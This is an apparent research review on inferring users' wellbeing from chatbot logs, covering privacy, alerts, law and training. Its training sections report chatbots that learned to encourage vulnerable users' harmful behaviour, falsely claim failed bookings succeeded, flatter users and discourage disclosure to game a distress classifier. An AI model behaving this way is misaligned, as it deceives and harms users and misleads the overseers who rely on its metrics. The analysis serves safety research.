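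Questions that always require an answer are especially risky. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking Claude about each user's attitude toward running. Claude might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, a model asked "What is troubling this user?" would find trouble in ordinary conversations, making distress look more common than it is. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

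Researchers could reduce the loss of privacy by doing the most intrusive work, reading logs and linking them to repeated surveys, with a small group of volunteers. A company could then run the tested classifier on its whole platform and release only totals with random noise added. Most of the loss of privacy would fall on the volunteers, who would have agreed to it. The main weakness is that people who are ashamed of what they tell a chatbot are unlikely to volunteer, so the classifier might work less well for them.

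### What people agreed to

The table compares the basis for four kinds of research.

| Research | What users agreed to | What researchers could connect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT trial | Taking part in a study approved by an ethics board | Conversations and repeated questionnaires |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | Giving their past conversations to a study approved by an ethics board | Conversations and a depression questionnaire |
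| OpenAI's platform study | OpenAI's general data policy, plus an optional survey | Labels over time and, for heavy users, survey answers |
| Anthropic's research with Clio | Anthropic's general privacy policy | Nothing about individuals, only descriptions and counts of groups |

People in the trial knew that researchers would study what they typed, so they may have held back. The 766 people whose histories Sehgal and colleagues studied had written most of their messages before they heard of the study, so they could write freely and decide later whether to share.

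Users in the platform study had neither advantage. Someone who accepts a company's terms to get help with a spreadsheet probably hasn't considered that the company may later assess how lonely they are. But a study that relies on a general policy can include people who would never volunteer, which makes its results more representative.

Researchers can ask people more directly without recruiting them for a trial. For example, Anthropic tells participants in its Anthropic Interviewer studies that it may combine their answers with privacy-preserving summaries of how they use Claude.

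A user's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the log. Someone who asks for advice about a suicidal brother also discloses the brother's condition without his consent.

### Uses aimed at one person

Companies also use automated detection to decide how to treat particular users. The least intrusive response is to move the conversation to a different model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. Nobody else learns anything about the user, although a sudden change of tone may upset someone attached to the first model.

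ChatGPT can notify parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional version for adults in May 2026. The user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case and decides whether to send the alert. The team usually aims to finish its review within an hour.

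The alert gives the contact a general reason for concern but no chat details or transcript. The reviewers still learn about the user's situation, so the user loses some privacy even if the reviewers decide not to send an alert. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not accurately reflect what the user is experiencing.

**Police.** OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*. The company investigates potentially serious cases using structured criteria and the help of mental health and behavioral experts. Its criteria for a referral are flexible because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of planned violence. Flexible criteria could catch a real threat that a strict rule would miss, but they also make it harder for users to know what will lead to a police visit.

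OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and said it would not place them near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Keeping that promise requires software that identifies those conversations. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize ads in most countries, and said it would exclude topics such as health. Loneliness may not count as a health topic, but it could help an advertiser judge when someone is easy to persuade.

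Courts can order companies to hand over users' conversations. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations suing it over copyright, a dispute in which the users had no part. Labels inferred from conversations can also become evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, and their complaint states that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Those flags supported the family's case, but someone in a custody dispute with a user might seek similar records to use against them.

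### When a company sees danger and does nothing

The Raine complaint is also an argument for acting on labels. A teenager could die if a company's software detects that he may be in danger and the company ignores the warning to protect his privacy.

A mass shooting in Canada drew more attention to the same argument in 2026. Police allege that 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge in February before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said its automated system had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers examined the account and the company banned it, but the reviewers did not find the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI then required for a police referral.

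The Logic reported that Canadian ministers threatened to change the law quickly if OpenAI did not improve how it reports such concerns. OpenAI has since said it would have sent the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to police under its newer policy, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a law that would require companies to report clear threats and have an independent group of experts decide difficult cases.

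The case is a weak argument for inferring more about users, because the software had already found the account and the failure was in deciding what to do next. A lower threshold for referrals would probably catch more dangerous people, but it would also send police to more people who had written something alarming and meant no harm. A police visit can itself be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

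Sehgal and colleagues argue against "silent screening", in which a company searches private histories for signs of depression without telling users. Their best model is so weak that screening with it would expose many people to unwanted attention and still miss many of those with symptoms. If users found out, some would stop confiding in the chatbot, and the company would be less likely to notice when they needed help.

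These arguments concern different kinds of evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. A message that describes a suicide plan is direct evidence of danger, though a reader must still rule out fiction. A change in someone's pronouns or bedtime is weak evidence of an emotional state they haven't mentioned. A company can reasonably have a person review such messages and ignore such changes.

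The hardest cases fall in between, such as a user who never mentions suicide but sounds more hopeless each month. For these users, offering help inside the chat is safer than sending an alert, because a mistaken offer does little harm and nobody else has to know. Trusted Contact handles consent well because adults choose it in advance, but people with nobody to name, who may need help the most, cannot use it.

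### What the law covers

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about a person's physical or mental health. A company generally may not process such data without an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. A label such as "depressed" or "suicidal" very likely counts as health data. "Lonely" is less certain because loneliness is not an illness, but it could count if the company uses it to estimate someone's mental health.

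These rules can apply even when the company is only guessing about a user's mental health, because a weak or mistaken inference can still be health data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive if it reveals a protected characteristic indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though customers might be buying them for someone else.

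The GDPR also covers labels stored under an internal identifier instead of a name, as long as the company can connect them to the user. It exempts totals that are truly anonymous. European users can ask for a copy of their personal data and for corrections to it, and this should include labels stored with their accounts.

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover most of the classifiers in this field. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioral characteristics such as face or voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines confirm that analyzing the emotion in a written text falls outside this definition, but analyzing how someone types can fall within it.

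The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition would cover a program that labels a user's tone of voice, but not one that analyzes a transcript of the same words. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires those who use it elsewhere to inform the people concerned. The ban would not apply to an employer that ran a text classifier on its staff's chatbot logs, but the GDPR would.

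The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to a consumer's conversations with a chatbot. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by algorithm. Companies need consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the person asked for, and people can sue over violations. Utah bars companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling users' identifiable health information or messages, with limited exceptions, and from using those messages to target ads. Illinois prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states.

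Other state laws require some detection. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and responding to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Both laws concern what users express, so companies can comply by responding to messages about suicide or self-harm, without searching users' histories for signs of illnesses they never mentioned.

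## What can go wrong when the inferences are used to train the chatbot?

Developers can use inferences about wellbeing in three ways when they build a chatbot. Before release, they can test how the model replies to people who seem distressed or attached to it. They can train the model to reply well when a conversation shows signs of distress or attachment. They can also reward the model when a classifier infers that the user is doing better.

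In both testing and response training, a grader judges the chatbot's reply. If a user writes "You're the only one I can talk to", the grader checks whether the reply was kind, honest and safe. Rewarding the chatbot based on the user's inferred emotional state is much riskier, because the score depends on what the user types next, which the chatbot can influence without helping the user.

### What developers do now

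OpenAI's October 2025 work combined testing with response training. The company wrote taxonomies, which are detailed guides to sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' replies. In one published example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The chatbot thanks them, says it is there to add to what other people give them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

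The table shows OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations. An automated grader compared the updated GPT-5 with the previous version, while clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

| Topic | Compliant replies, previous GPT-5 | Compliant replies, updated GPT-5 | Drop in undesired replies since GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |
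| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |

On emotional reliance, the share of replies that the automated grader marked non-compliant fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%. The clinicians found a much smaller drop, 42%, though the two figures use different baselines. OpenAI also uses the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high automated score mainly shows that the model has learned the taxonomies.

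Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If they called half of the replies undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and 74% agreement would mean a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. If they called only a fifth undesirable, the same agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.19. Clinicians evidently differ on what a good reply is, so training on their ratings means choosing between their views.

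Both companies have since made such tests routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card* includes mental health and emotional reliance in the safety review before release. The *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains that language models grade whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence. Anthropic included user wellbeing in its standard safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. In its earlier tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that some replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely fixed the problem on Claude.ai by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, and said it was working on a fix in training.

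There is no clear public evidence that a major developer rewards its chatbot for improving users' inferred wellbeing, but some may do so privately, since companies rarely publish a full list of their reward signals. Researchers have tried it on a small scale. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes chatbots trained partly on how positive users' messages sounded and whether users laughed, each with a weight of 0.10 in the total reward.

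### The case for a wellbeing signal

The signals that companies already have can reward the wrong behavior. A person who gets what they need in five minutes counts for less, when measured by time spent, than one who can't stop. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return every day to a chatbot they depend on, and someone who has recovered from a breakup may stop using it.

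Approval ratings have a different weakness because they judge replies one at a time and so miss harm that builds up over many of them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer "They're probably just busy" may be reasonable each time, but over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the situation. The paper also cites research in which sycophantic models, which flatter users or agree too readily, made people more dependent and less inclined to help others.

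Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in Claude users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they rated conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

When the log contained signs that the distortion had actually happened, ratings fell well below average for distorted value judgments and actions, where users often expressed regret, but stayed above average for users who had adopted false beliefs. People who have been misled usually don't know it, so they have no reason to give a thumbs-down. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, because each of them rated only the conversation they had.

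Developers often train a chatbot using scores from a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer, rather than training directly on raw ratings. To test one such model, Sharma and colleagues generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from groups of increasing size. Picking from a larger group imitates stronger training, so the share of disempowering replies among those picked should rise if the preference model favors them and fall if it penalizes them.

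The share of disempowering replies barely changed. The raw ratings might suggest that this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, would strongly favor such replies, but it did not. However, it would do little to correct a chatbot that already gave them. The evidence is limited because the prompts were artificial and the grader sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

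### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

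The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. It was also researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. In a statement reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

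A measure of how users are doing over time might have shown what the approval ratings did not. Whether it would also work as a reward depends on how training affects the measure.

### How optimizing a proxy breaks it

Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users are distressed. Of these, 60% say so in their messages, and a classifier catches 80% of those who do, so it flags 480 people. The developer wants fewer distressed users, so it rewards the chatbot for reducing the number of flags. Training produces a version that changes the subject whenever feelings come up, and now only 30% of the distressed users mention their distress. The classifier flags 240 people, half as many as before, even though the users are no less distressed.

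The table compares this version with two that really help. It leaves out false alarms.

| Version of the chatbot | Distressed users | Share who say so | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 60% | 480 |
| Discourages people from talking about distress | 1,000 | 30% | 240 |
| Relieves 100 people's distress | 900 | 60% | 432 |
| Relieves 100 people's distress and makes it easier to talk | 900 | 75% | 540 |

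Relieving 100 people's distress removes 48 flags, while discouraging disclosure removes 240. The chatbot version that helps people and also makes it easier for them to talk gets the worst score. The classifier works equally well in every row. Discouraging disclosure also makes the log less useful for safety, because 240 people who would have been flagged, and perhaps offered help, no longer are.

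This can happen without the chatbot intending it, because reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely if a high score tends to follow it, whatever the reason for the score. Changing the subject is easier than relieving someone's depression, which may take months, and it can raise the score within a single conversation.

More accurate labels would only partly solve the problem. Current labels are poor at identifying distressed individuals, but errors unrelated to the chatbot's behavior tend to cancel out over millions of conversations. Errors that the chatbot can cause do not, because training selects the replies that cause them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in sycophancy. The reward model learns to give higher scores to replies that mirror the user's views, and the chatbot then learns to exaggerate its agreement.

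A chatbot could also raise its score by cheering people up briefly. If the classifier is applied to the last few messages, praising the user just before they leave can raise the score as much as a lasting improvement would, even if the user feels terrible the next morning.

The chatbot can also learn to exploit the classifier's blind spots. If the classifier misses distress that people hide behind humor, training will favor replies that lead sad people to joke. If it also labels the chatbot's own words, the chatbot can learn to drop pet names while remaining just as intimate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a reply can validate a user's assumptions without explicitly agreeing, so a classifier that looks for phrases such as "you're right" would miss this kind of validation.

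The average wellbeing score also rises when unhappy users leave. Suppose 80 users score 7 out of 10 and 20 score 2, for an average of 6.0. If half of the unhappy users stop using the chatbot, the average among those who remain rises to 6.4, although nobody's score has changed. A developer that tracked only active users would count this as an improvement in wellbeing.

Rewarding independence can backfire too. A chatbot that answers every personal message by recommending friends or a therapist will probably receive fewer personal messages, which will lead to fewer labels for dependence. The label can't distinguish users who may have made friends from those who may have nobody else to talk to and have stopped trying.

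### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They rewarded the chatbot for approval rather than inferred wellbeing, but a chatbot can influence both through what it says.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. They trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, generated new ones with the updated version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

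| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree with the user's views, even extreme ones |

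In the first version of the therapy-style chats, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore created two groups of users. Background descriptions suggested that one group was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the other was independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

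Such targeting is hard to notice. If the chatbot harms only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Wellbeing labels could make the problem worse, because a chatbot given the label "potentially dependent" in its input would not need to work out who was vulnerable.

One of the two main remedies the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy-style chats, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

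The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every scenario. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage people from traveling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Williams and colleagues also found that the trained models' written reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, which might have reassured a developer who checked only that reasoning.

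The problem also appeared in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. But the experiment used simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their feedback was unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit vulnerable users, but weak evidence about how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

### Training on simulated emotions

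Later work used emotion itself as the reward. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, trained a small open model to comfort simulated users. Each simulated user had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After every reply, the language model playing the user updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. Conversations lasted at most ten turns, and the chatbot's reward was the final score divided by 100.

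Reinforcement learning raised the model's average emotion score on the main test from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended badly fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's mathematical ability barely changed.

It is much less clear that the score measures anyone's wellbeing. By default, the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the chatbot may have learned what DeepSeek-V3 responds to. Wang and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable" because each score follows from the simulator's explicit reasoning, but nobody compared the scores with the feelings of people who had talked to the trained model. The researchers did show that the model's higher scores did not come simply from longer replies.

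The trained model used much more praise and empathy, while advice and analysis of the user's problem remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move toward genuine empathy, but we would also expect it if the model had found the quickest way to improve a mood within ten turns. Their category for deep empathy includes sharing "the supporter's own story", so a chatbot could be credited with deep empathy for inventing a past. The model was also instructed to improve its friend's mood or make the relationship closer, which could encourage the kind of attachment that other developers test for.

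Wang and colleagues also tried simulated users who were more demanding and said less about their feelings. Models trained with these users did worse. On the main test, the best design scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and a version that didn't reason before replying scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. Many real people are reserved too, so a chatbot whose training depends on users showing their emotions may learn little from them.

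*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) used a simpler reward for a chatbot that helps with practical tasks. A simulated user reacted to several possible replies to the same message, and each reply scored +1, 0 or −1 for a positive, neutral or negative reaction. The method compared the replies with one another, so the chatbot got no credit merely because a user was already cheerful. This improves on rewarding good moods in general, but the reward depended only on the user's next reaction, so it could not reflect regret that a user might feel a week later.

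### Social reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to relationships in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They define social reward hacking as an AI using social cues to shape what a user wants or perceives, which earns the AI short-term rewards but harms the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. The rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings.

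The chatbot may flatter users or discourage them from leaving, as some Replika chatbots did when users tried to delete the app. Neither the chatbot nor the user has to intend harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that unintended cases may be the most worrying, because people can at least recognize and defend against a scammer.

A chatbot can learn to use its relationship with people to increase its reward, and how it does so depends on the reward. A chatbot rewarded for personal disclosures may press people for their secrets, while the one in the worked example earns its reward by keeping people quiet.

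Kirk and colleagues also argue that a long relationship with a chatbot can change what a user wants and how they judge the chatbot. This is a problem even for a reward based on surveys, which would avoid many of a classifier's mistakes. Someone who has gradually replaced their friends with a chatbot may honestly report feeling well supported, and rewarding that answer may encourage the replacement. Asking how much time the person spends with other people would help reveal the change, but it would not show whether the person is worse off.

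### Keeping the measure honest

The simplest protection is to use wellbeing labels only for monitoring and never as a reward, so that they don't directly change the chatbot's behavior. But developers can still optimize for a label by accident. If a company builds 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the fewest distress flags, it may have selected the version that best discourages people from talking. Sharma and colleagues selected replies in a similar way, using a preference model to choose the best of many. Monitoring is safe only if the company investigates why distress flags fell before treating the drop as a success.

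Surveys can provide the independent check. A company could ask a random sample of consenting users how they are doing, days or weeks after their conversations, and keep the answers out of training. If 10% of 2,000 respondents report distress, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the survey would easily detect a real fall to 5%. If distress flags halve while the survey result stays at 10%, something is wrong with the flags. The sample has to include people who have stopped using the chatbot, or the company will again miss unhappy users who left.

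Anderson and colleagues propose eventually using such follow-ups as training signals, once researchers have validated them. This would at least reward something closer to users' actual wellbeing. But a company that trained on the answers could no longer use them as an independent check, so it would need a separate set of outcomes that it never used in training.

Using several measures helps only if they fail in different ways. Three classifiers that analyze the same messages will all miss a person who says nothing. A classifier, a later survey and a record of time spent with friends are less likely to all be wrong at once. Human readers can add another check, as the expert testers did before the GPT-4o update, if the company is willing to delay a release when they disagree with the metrics. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behavior can block a release even when other results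 look good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

Developers can also limit how strongly training pursues a measure. They can give it a small weight, stop training early or penalize particular shortcuts. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for mirroring the user's emotions:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

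Similarity measures how closely the emotional tone of the reply matches the user's message. The penalty is 0.05 at a similarity of 0.8 and zero at 0.3 or below, so the chatbot gains nothing by being hostile. These numbers are a theoretical starting point. The penalty is also another imperfect proxy, because it would discourage a sad reply to a bereaved person while allowing a cheerful reply that endorses a terrible plan. Such limits may slow the damage, but harmful behavior emerged after only a few rounds in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so stopping early is not enough by itself.

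Rewarding good replies is a better option for now than rewarding improvement in users' wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring whether a reply helps someone tolerate uncertainty, consider another person's view, or feel supported without having every belief endorsed. A chatbot can learn to fake these qualities too, and researchers still need to test whether such replies lead to better outcomes. But silencing a distressed user or driving them away would not raise the score. The evidence supports using wellbeing labels to find conversations that need a careful reply and surveys to check whether those replies help, but it does not yet support using either as a reward.

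### Who decides how users should feel?

Some people object to the goal of making users feel better, however well a company measures their feelings. A grieving widow may not want a chatbot to lift her mood. A worker who is angry about unpaid wages may have good reason to stay angry, and a chatbot rewarded for users' contentment might calm him down when he should be calling a lawyer. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, and warn that an AI that substitutes its judgments for theirs can disempower them even when its intentions are good.

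Users also disagree about what helps. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions of sycophancy and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings about it or related behavior. One poster who had supported severely depressed people described ChatGPT's affirmation as healing. Another described people drifting away from friends because ChatGPT kept telling them they were right. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit everyone.

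Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already influence users through the signals they choose. Training on approval or engagement also favors certain outcomes, and companies do this without telling anyone. They propose leaving the ordinary chatbot as it is and adding at least one optional mode designed for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any pushback, and users could overrule it or switch modes.

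This answers much of the objection, especially if users set the goal themselves. Someone who wants to see friends more often can ask the chatbot to help with that, and later report in a survey whether it did. The company then doesn't have to decide how happy anyone should be. But Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. Choice also offers the least protection to people already deeply attached to a flattering chatbot, since they have little reason to choose the coach.
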